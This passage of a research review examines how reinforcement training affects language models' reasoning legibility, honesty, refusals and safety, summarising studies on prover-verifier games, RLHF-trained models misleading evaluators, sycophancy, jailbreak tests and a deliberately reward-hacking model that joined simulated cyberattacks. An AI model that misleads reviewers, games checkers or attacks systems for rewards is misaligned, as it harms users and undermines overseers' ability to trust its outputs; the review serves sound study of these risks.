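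Another pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, examined the claim that pressure for short answers is pushing models towards a compressed language of their own, which goes further than Schoen's claim. He gave DeepSeek-V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the names, but this often saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while the model's abbreviations "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and the same passage took 89 with the names and other words written out.

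A private code developed to save tokens should not be longer than plain English. 1a3orn argues that the model had learned from pretraining what hurried human notes look like and was imitating them. He cites occasional Chinese phrases in which the right character is replaced by one that sounds the same, a common mistake among people who type Chinese phonetically. The model doesn't type, so it could only have picked up that mistake from human text.

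This is a persuasive argument against an invented shorthand in V3.2, although shorthand learned from people can still be hard to read. The argument has little bearing on Schoen's main claim. According to 1a3orn, DeepSeek rewarded V3.2 for consistent language and penalized it for length, so the model's reward didn't depend on correct answers alone. Words can also drift in meaning without saving tokens, and 1a3orn acknowledges that his argument didn't address drift.

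Later OpenAI models don't settle the matter either. Published extracts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of o3's odd words, but two chains of thought from GPT-5.2 do not. Apollo tested GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, and found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, 34 times the share for GPT-5. Schoen counts this as evidence against the idea that OpenAI made a mistake with o3 and then fixed it. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the later models partly on o3's reasoning, which would mean that they inherited its habits and are not separate evidence. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

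This dispute is related to a separate debate over whether the words in a chain of thought matter at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text without hurting performance on a formal task. Kambhampati compares such text to mumbling that jogs the memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that the company's model reasons as a person would. If Kambhampati is right, a model can get correct answers whether or not its words keep their normal meanings, so training would put little pressure on the model to preserve or change those meanings.

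### Experiments with training settings

Researchers can use small experiments to find which settings produce strange text, because they control the whole process. A team in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, used GRPO to train two models distilled from R1 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) on maths problems, and had an AI judge score the readability of their reasoning.

The strongest effect came from temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If the model gives token $w$ a probability of $p(w)$, sampling at temperature $T$ changes it to

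$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w'} p(w')^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million. At temperature 1, the model picks an unsuitable token 1% of the time. At temperature 1.5, each unsuitable token gets a weight of $10^{-4}$, for a total of 1, compared with 0.99 for the sensible token. The model then picks an unsuitable token about half the time. Real probabilities are less uniform, but a modest increase in temperature can still produce a lot of random words.

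The SPAR team's smaller model wrote more and more strange tokens as it trained on school maths problems at temperature 1.5 with a small extra reward for unpredictable output. Its accuracy held steady or rose. At temperature 1.3, or without the extra reward, the strange tokens increased little or not at all. Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in several independent runs, usually between stretches of clear reasoning, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore them. In a longer run on a larger problem set, high temperature alone produced strange tokens, and some remained even when the team later sampled the model at temperature 1.

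The team also tried to make the model compress its reasoning by rewarding answers close to a set length. The model learned to hit a 50-token target almost exactly, but it mostly stopped doing useful calculations. In another run, the team gradually lowered the target, and answers shrank to about 180 tokens. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the reasoning was still generally legible. The team found no good example of reasoning that was compressed, unreadable and still effective.

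Finally, the team rewarded the model for drifting from the starting model, reversing the usual penalty. The model often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, an easy way to drift without spoiling the answer. With a training temperature of 0.3, the text often stayed normal throughout.

Rewarding a model for reasoning at greater length than a task needs can also produce nonsense. Another researcher trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events. Its chains of thought got shorter because reasoning helped so little on this task. A reward for staying near 1,000 tokens led to strange, rambling sentences, and a target of 1,600 led to gibberish. A looser target around 600 gave normal text. The researcher had deleted most of the logs, so the evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that some strange text is padding.

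These results support nostalgebraist's view that the details of training matter a lot. They are a much weaker test of Schoen's claim about long training, because the SPAR models had already learned to reason from R1's text, which gave them a readable starting point, and the runs were tiny compared with R1-Zero's. The team suggests that with longer training, a model might learn to use tokens that begin as noise, but none of the experiments tested this.

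### What developers don't disclose

Outsiders usually can't compare large models because they can't see what the models wrote and don't know how developers trained the reasoning text. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had solved a well-known maths problem, it released a summary of the model's reasoning that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can't tell from such a summary whether the original reasoning was readable.

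Anthropic's Claude shows how missing information about training can mislead. Its readable reasoning looked like good evidence for nostalgebraist's view, because Anthropic had said it stopped directly rewarding the reasoning text before Claude 4.5. It later emerged that some of this text had still reached the systems that scored the models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) warns that later models could inherit some of the effects if Anthropic uses these models' reasoning to start training them. Schoen had long suspected that training had shaped Claude's tidy style. Nostalgebraist replies that nobody knows whether the accidental exposure made Claude's text clearer, since deliberate training on reasoning seems to have made o3's text worse.

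He also objects more broadly that no observation could count against Schoen's theory if an unreadable model is evidence for drift and a readable one only shows that the developer must have done something to prevent it. Schoen similarly objects that one can always explain an unreadable model afterwards as a mistake in its training.

Disclosure could make a readable model much stronger evidence, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a model whose reasoning text nobody trains has a 20% chance of being readable on Schoen's view and an 80% chance on nostalgebraist's, and that training the text raises the chance to 90% on both. A readable model known to have had no such training would then favour nostalgebraist's view by 4 to 1. If there were instead a 90% chance that the developer had trained the text without saying so, the probability of a readable model would be 83% on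 Schoen's view and 89% on nostalgebraist's, and the same observation would favour nostalgebraist's view by only 1.07 to 1. Under these assumptions, even several readable models from developers that don't disclose their training would be weaker evidence than one whose full published recipe included no training on the reasoning text.

R1-Zero nearly meets that standard. DeepSeek published its weights and described its rewards, none of which depended on how readable the reasoning was. However, its base model's data included assistant text, which complicates the comparison. A useful re-run would first check that the hosted copy reproduces DeepSeek's published maths scores, then have both people and an AI judge read its reasoning on a range of questions.

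## Two experiments on whether people can check a model's answers

An AI judge's legibility score indirectly measures whether people can follow a text. Two experiments from 2024 tested people directly, giving them a short time to decide whether a model's answers were right. One used school maths problems and found that training for correct answers alone made solutions harder to check. The other used reading comprehension and programming, and found that training for something like human approval led people to accept more wrong answers. Other researchers have since challenged the reading comprehension results.

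### Training for correct answers alone

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family and a large set of grade-school word problems, most of them written by ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned the models lightly on maths text, some of it written by people, so that the models' solutions were readable at the start. They then trained a model using PPO with a reward that depended only on the final answer, much like R1-Zero's accuracy reward.

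The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also got longer because it started solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

To measure the effect on readers, the team had 75 contractors judge solutions the model wrote before training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps. Half of the solutions were wrong. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and had to judge the whole solution rather than the final answer. They became slower and less accurate as training went on. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was steepest where checking matters most, on problems that the model could not reliably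 solve.

This is better evidence than the AI-judged scores for R1, because people read the solutions and the team knew which ones were wrong. But some of the extra errors may come from length alone. Contractors who ran out of time had to guess from the part they had read, and longer solutions make running out of time more likely. The team did not separate the effect of length from that of confusing text.

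### Adding a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to make the solutions easier to check without asking people which ones were clear. They used a strong model, the prover, to write solutions and a much weaker model, the verifier, to score them. The main verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

Ideally, the pair would be complete, meaning that the prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. It would also be sound, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. The team proved that both properties hold exactly when an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome, with the verifier committing to a rule first and the prover then giving its best response. The proof doesn't guarantee either property for real networks, so the team tried to approximate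 them in the experiments.

In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula with known answers in place of a labeller's choices. The prover then trained by reinforcement learning to write convincing solutions, which had to be correct if its prompt gave it the helpful role and incorrect if it gave it the "sneaky" role. Both models restarted from their original weights in the next round, but the verifier's new training data included solutions from earlier provers, so tricks that had worked before were less likely to work again.

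For each problem and role, the team subtracted the average verifier score from each solution's score to get $V'$. The reward for a solution $z$ was then

$$R(z) = \begin{cases} V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role,} \\ -V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0 \text{ and the answer does not suit the role,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V'(z) \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions. A clear, correct one scores 3, a wrong but plausible one scores 2, a correct but muddled one scores 0, and a wrong, muddled one scores −1. The average is 1, so the values of $V'$ are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The clear, correct solution gets a reward of 2 and each of the others gets −1. R1-Zero's reward would give the correct but muddled solution credit for being correct, but this reward does not. In the sneaky role, the same four solutions would get −2, 1, −1 and −1, so only the plausible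 wrong one would earn a positive reward.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's. In an example from OpenAI, the model had to work out the age of a girl's father. The starting model gave two terse calculations. After five rounds, the model stated each person's age and explained where each number came from. This later solution was longer but easier to follow.

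The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to spot. One late solution divided 1,150 square feet of wall by the 400 that a gallon of paint covers and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore bought four gallons instead of three, and every later step followed correctly from that mistake. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors that the team considers potentially flawed. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline. (Practice would have pushed their accuracy up.)

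The method worked only with a verifier of a suitable size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the prover became weak and repetitive. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, developers can't assume that a stronger AI judge will make a model's writing clearer to people.

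The legibility reward did not come from human feedback, but people had written some of the maths text that gave the prover its readable starting style. The verifier needed problems with known answers, so the method is limited to much the same subjects as RLVR.

### The accuracy cost of legibility

Legibility training raised accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with legibility training and 80% with correctness training, which would mean that the starting model scored around 40%.

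Training for legibility may reduce accuracy by less than this comparison suggests. The same model was trained to play both roles, and its accuracy as the helpful prover fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it was also learning to give wrong answers. The correctness-only model might also have balanced accuracy and legibility better earlier in training. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped it at a less accurate but more legible point, though they knew of no principled way to choose one.

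The prover also had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, whereas a person can work through a problem in messy notes before writing a clean proof. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its reasoning into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat as a solver on school maths problems, then trained a separate translator to rewrite the solver's work for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, and the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single model trained using roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method scored 22.3%.

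So rewriting a solution for a weak verifier need not reduce accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that people find the result clearer. Kim and Lee ran no human test and judged the translations from samples, which became shorter and more structured over the rounds. They also warn that the 22.3% may be low partly because the single model lacked space to reason before writing its proof.

A translator can also make a wrong solution look better. It has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, and Kim and Lee's reward then does little to encourage it to signal the error. A translation of a wrong solution loses 2 points if its verifier score is below average and at most about 1.7 if the score is above average, so training still favours the more convincing translation. This leaves the verifier to catch the error, which a person reading without one might miss.

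### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns from judges who miss errors. They suspected it would learn to produce answers that look right, even though no one intended to train it to mislead.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO using two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors.

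In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek code model wrote solutions to contest problems. The team did not have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so it imitated human judges with a program. A pilot study had found that people typically tried two or three simple tests, so the model got a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts, which was 0.63.

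The team then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Approval rose after training in every case, but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
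|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. In the first row, evaluators did worse with the trained model than they would have by tossing a coin. Evaluators didn't try less hard after the model was trained, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

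The evaluators' comments help explain the change. The original reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued consistently for one side, inventing statistics or picking quotations that seemed to support that side. The trained code model wrote more tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

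In the programming experiment, the reward came from a checker with too few tests. No person rated the programs during training, so the result is not really about human feedback. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts from zero and replaces that only with a larger number. It works for 3, 1, 2 and for 5, 9, but returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. A checker with two simple tests would probably reward it, and a hurried programmer would probably accept it too. RLVR with weak tests could therefore teach a model to write code that misleads people, even if no one labels an answer.

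### The challenge to the reading results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and argued that faults in the set-up could explain much of the effect. In the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened and full passages, and in more than 86% of cases it judged that the shortened one lacked the information needed to answer the question.

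A model in that position can learn to argue well but can't learn to be right very often. The critics found that the starting model chose answer B 88.5% of the time, and their trained copies almost always gave the same letter. Such a model will be right about half the time however persuasive it becomes, which would produce the flat accuracy and rising approval.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. In their re-run of the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. This no longer happened, so they concluded that the reward hacking had disappeared.

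That conclusion is only partly convincing. A rising reward with flat accuracy is still close to what Wen and colleagues reported, and Chandna and colleagues did not have people judge the new model's answers. However, the run with full passages is good evidence that a model will often learn to answer correctly if it has the information it needs and the reward model can recognise a correct answer.

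In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also said that developers with limited computing power often have to shorten inputs. The first point is reasonable, and an appendix table in their paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But that point doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question.

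The programming results have held up better. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they did not re-run the experiment. Only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

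### Confusing answers and misleading ones

Wen and colleagues also trained their models for correctness alone, which allows a comparison with the maths study. The reading model was rewarded only for choosing the right answer, and the code model only for passing all of a problem's tests. Both became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than it did after the approval-style training. Evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated when judging programs.

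This seems to conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness made solutions harder to check. One likely reason is that evaluators could check the programs by running them, without understanding all of the code. The programs also had to be short, while the maths model had room to solve a problem several times in one answer. Whether training for correct answers makes text harder to check seems to depend on how much the model writes and what tools the reader has.

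The kind of mistake a reader makes matters too. After correctness-only training, the reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, and many evaluators marked "unsure". After approval-style training, evaluators more often accepted a wrong answer with complete confidence, which leaves a reader no reason to ask someone else or look for another source, as a doubtful reader might. The contractors' error rate in the maths study combines accepting wrong solutions with rejecting right ones, so it doesn't show which mistake became more common. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a mathematical model of a person checking a fixed language model's answer, with separate limits on these two errors.

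Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for its verifier score. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that they retrained the verifier on the prover's mistakes after each round. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly. This result comes from the same flawed pilot study, so it is only weak evidence that the legibility gains depended on combining the verifier's score with a check of the answer.

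The time limits probably increased the effects in both studies. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Many users are just as rushed, but an expert reviewing an important result can take hours and run far more tests. Neither study measured how much extra time would help. The tasks were also narrow, and the models in the reading and programming study were small even for 2024.

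Neither 2024 study tested a reasoning model like R1. In both, people judged the text the model presented as its answer. A developer could make R1's final solutions easier to check, perhaps with a translator, and leave the chain of thought as confusing as before. Kirchner and colleagues see some advantage in leaving the chain of thought alone, because training it to look good could limit the model's accuracy and teach the model to hide its intentions. Users could then check a clear solution, but could not assume that it described how the model had reached the answer.

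## Refusals, honesty and opinions without preference training

People who compare answers also judge whether a model should have answered, whether it admitted what it didn't know, and whether it took sides. A model without preference training was never rewarded based on those judgments, but it still avoids some harmful answers and favours some opinions. Base models show where this behaviour starts. Studies of models trained with checkers are harder to interpret because many start from assistants that had already learned to refuse, and therefore measure whether earlier safety training survives.

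### Harmful requests to base models

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 requests from five safety test sets, on topics including hate speech and physical danger. The prompt marked each request as coming from a user and started the assistant's reply with "Let's think step by step". A classifier then labelled each answer as harmful or not.

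Across the five sets, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful answers to 26% of requests, and its assistant version to 14.5%. The base model's other answers may not all have been refusals, because the classifier flags only unambiguous harm. It also passes answers that ramble or change the subject, and unprompted base models often do both. A base model that can't produce a usable answer therefore scores as safe as one that refuses. A prompt that made the model more useful might also make it more harmful, unless the prompt included an example of a refusal, as URIAL's does.

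Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised for maths, gave harmful answers to 60% of the same requests. The two base models were 34 points apart, while the general base model and its assistant version were less than 12 points apart. At least with this prompt, differences in pretraining can matter more than assistant training. One possible reason for the gap between the base models is that the maths model treats whatever comes before "Let's think step by step" as a problem to solve.

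Preference training can reduce harmful answers further, depending on the method. When Janiak and colleagues compared four preference methods on the original LLaMA-7B, PPO and direct preference optimization were the safest. ORPO used the same data but was the least safe of the four, and its safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar requests. Plain SFT was also less safe, but the comparison is unfair because the preference methods used about 10,800 extra safety examples, while the SFT stage used only general instructions.

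### The range of opinions before and after RLHF

The best-known study of models' opinions is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues. They gave nine models multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer with the replies of 60 groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback shifted towards those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

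The tuned models' opinions also became much narrower. The tuned model text-davinci-003 assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden's performance as president, although the American public was divided. A base model spreads its probability over several answers because its training text was written by people who disagree. As with calibration, a reward that slightly favors one answer can remove most of that spread.

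The models in that study are now very old. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 newer chat models, and most came out left of centre. The five base models he tested did not, but their answers were so incoherent that he called the results inconclusive. Any comparison of this kind has the same problem, because a base model that picks options almost at random will look moderate.

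Multiple-choice surveys may also be a poor guide to how assistants answer users. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely instead of choosing an option. The surveys are reasonable evidence that tuning narrows the spread of probabilities across fixed options, but weaker evidence that a base model has moderate opinions, or any stable opinions.

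### Whether base models flatter users

Language models can tell users what they want to hear even without training on human feedback, though many people attribute this behavior to labelers, who may prefer answers that agree with them. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a user's short self-description that revealed the user's politics or philosophical views, then asked them to choose between two answers to a related question. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, chose the answer that suited the user more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about research on language models. Models without RLHF did this about as often as models with it.

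In 2023 nostalgebraist ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's base models. He found little or no flattery at any model size, and it didn't increase with size. Two tuned OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did flatter users. He concluded that not every large base model learns flattery from pretraining.

Both results can be right, because they concern different companies' models. Pretraining data and prompt layout could each affect the result. The test is also ambiguous for a base model, which has no fixed role in a conversation. Suppose the prompt describes a retired conservative from Texas and ends with a question about whether government should be smaller. A yes may be sycophancy toward the Texan, or just a prediction of what the Texan would say next. To separate the two, a test could include a factual error from the user, such as a wrong date, make clear that someone else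 is replying, and check whether the model repeats the error.

RLVR rewards a model for agreeing with a user only when agreement leads to the correct answer. This removes one likely cause of flattery but does little to correct the starting model's existing tendency to flatter, because maths problems rarely include a user's opinion.

### Harmful requests after training with checkers

Cho and colleagues argue that RLVR should leave safety alone, and they support this with a proof as well as experiments. They treat a response as following one of several routes $r$, such as refusing or giving step-by-step instructions. Each route has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of passing the checker and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe. As before, the best solution to the usual objective multiplies each route's starting probability by $e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. With both terms computed from the starting probabilities,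 the average safety of the responses then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(s(r),\, e^{g(r)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{g(r)/\beta}\big]}.$$

If passing the checker is unrelated to safety, the covariance is 0 and safety stays the same. Suppose a model refuses a request 60% of the time and complies 40%. If the checker accepts refusals and compliant responses equally often, those shares don't change. If it accepts compliant responses 10 percentage points more often and $\beta$ is 0.1, compliance rises to 64%.

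Cho and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safety can change when this independence fails, but the limit is not very useful when $\beta$ is small. In their 7-billion-parameter runs $\beta$ was 0.0001, and at that value the model in the example would comply almost every time. The limit on the change would then be 1.22, which rules nothing out because a proportion can't change by more than 1.

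The bigger gap is between the proof and a real network, because the proof treats each prompt separately while a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on maths can therefore change the answers to requests that are absent from the training data, such as requests for a weapon. Early versions of InstructGPT similarly lost reading comprehension despite the drift penalty. Only experiments can show whether refusals are more durable.

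The table combines Cho and colleagues' five test sets, giving every request equal weight.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
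| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on reasoning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on reasoning (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

Cho and colleagues report that RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 points on average, while SFT raised it by about 25. The RLVR average combines large improvements in the two maths models with slightly worse results in the other four. On the largest test set, which has 1,000 requests, the 32-billion-parameter assistant's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. "Safety maintained" is therefore a fair summary of how RLVR compares with SFT, but it slightly overstates how well RLVR preserves safety in a model that already refuses well.

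Only the first three rows concern models without earlier assistant training. "Maintained" means something different for these models because they did not reliably refuse harmful requests to begin with, and training with checkers did not teach them to. The general base model began with almost twice its assistant version's rate of harmful answers and ended slightly higher. The maths model became less harmful under both algorithms, but still gave harmful answers to at least 39% of requests.

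The runs also stopped early, and behaviour that survives a short run might not survive one as long as R1-Zero's.

### Admitting that a question has no answer

A safe model should also decline when it has no basis for an answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with maths problems they had made unsolvable. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to remove a necessary number, make a condition vague or contradictory, or delete the question itself. Every prompt told the model being tested to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

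After PPO training on ordinary maths problems, two base models and two assistants all became less likely to say they didn't know. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% after. In one example, a model had to find which number someone had erased from a list of unknown length. It assumed the list had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

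The reward readily explains this drop, because "I don't know" earned the same 0 as a wrong answer. However, the drop was small in absolute terms, because all four models started with average refusal rates between 0 and about 20%. The base models in particular rarely said they didn't know, even with an explicit instruction. Neither pretraining nor the assistants' earlier training had made the models reliably admit ignorance.

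Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with damaged ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often each model declined to answer after ordinary training and after training on the mixture.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems: ordinary | Unanswerable word problems: mixture | Unanswerable factual questions: ordinary | Unanswerable factual questions: mixture |
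|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The general base model learned to decline almost as often as the assistants, although it took 100 to 150 training steps to level off, while the assistants often took fewer than 50. So a program can teach this behaviour without preference labels. The small maths model barely changed when 10% of the problems were damaged, but its average refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose to about 90% when 30% were damaged.

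The mixture also lowered accuracy on some ordinary problems. Suppose a model thinks a problem has a probability $q$ of being unanswerable, and that it would solve the problem with probability $a$ if it were answerable. Answering earns an average reward of $(1-q)a$, and declining earns $q$. The model does better by declining when

$$q > \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The threshold is one third for a problem the model would solve half the time, but only 4.8% for a hard problem it would solve 5% of the time. This reward therefore favors refusing hard problems even when the model estimates that they are probably sound. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on a set of 40 competition problems and mostly by less on easier sets, which fits this calculation, though Shi and colleagues do not report how much of the drop came from refusals.

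They also claim more broadly that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, since refusals spread from maths to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. This is harder to accept because the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, and all five answerable test sets were about maths. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The models also earned no reward for admitting ignorance about a question that has an answer, though users need that kind of honesty more often.

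The training labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and found that about 13% did not produce a proper unanswerable problem.

### When a model learns to cheat

A checker can also reward unwanted behaviour. Wen and colleagues trained a code model on two simple tests, and it learned to pass them with programs that were often wrong. The worry is that a model rewarded for cheating on one task will learn behaviour that carries over to other tasks.

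*training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) tests this with Hacker-Opus, a model deliberately trained to hack its rewards. Its developers placed it in simulations of recent unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems, and it took part in every attack. In a simulation involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, it attacked the site to get the answer key to its task. The version from before the reward-hacking training never launched an unauthorised attack.

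The comparison between the two versions makes the reward hacking a likely cause, though the researchers conclude only tentatively that it is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. They set out to produce a model that cheats, so the result doesn't show how likely ordinary RLVR is to produce one. It also doesn't show that leaving out human feedback is itself a problem, since a reward model can be hacked too and the starting version behaved well in these tests, whatever training it had received before.

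Hacker-Opus was also very hard to distinguish from a well-behaved model in normal alignment tests. A test that uses harmful requests, like those in Cho and colleagues' study, may therefore miss a change that appears only when cheating would help the model complete a task.

### Values that come from pretraining text

A base model learns to predict text written by people, which includes instructions for crimes but also laws, advice columns, apologies and arguments about what is right. Some of this text describes how AI systems behave, and the model may draw on those descriptions when it continues a conversation with an AI.

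In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

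This is better evidence than a comparison between two companies' base models, because the team controlled the pretraining data. It shows that a developer can change a model's later behaviour without preference labels or a reward. But the models were small, and a model that picks the good action in a written scenario may not act that way during a long task that rewards cheating.

The finding also makes it harder to treat a recent base model as free of human feedback. Its pretraining data can include refusals from AI assistants, so when it declines a request, it may be imitating an assistant that learned to decline from human labelers.

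### R1's safety tests, and the gap between knowing a rule and following it

DeepSeek has not published safety results for R1-Zero. The safety tests in *DeepSeek-R1* cover only the finished R1, DeepSeek's V3 and other companies' assistants. The last stage of R1's training used a safety reward model, so R1's scores don't show how a model behaves without safety feedback.

DeepSeek wrote 560 test questions in Chinese, 20 for each of 28 kinds of risk, and translated them into English. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or a bare refusal. DeepSeek then combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates, texts designed to get around a model's safety training.

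| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, plain questions | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
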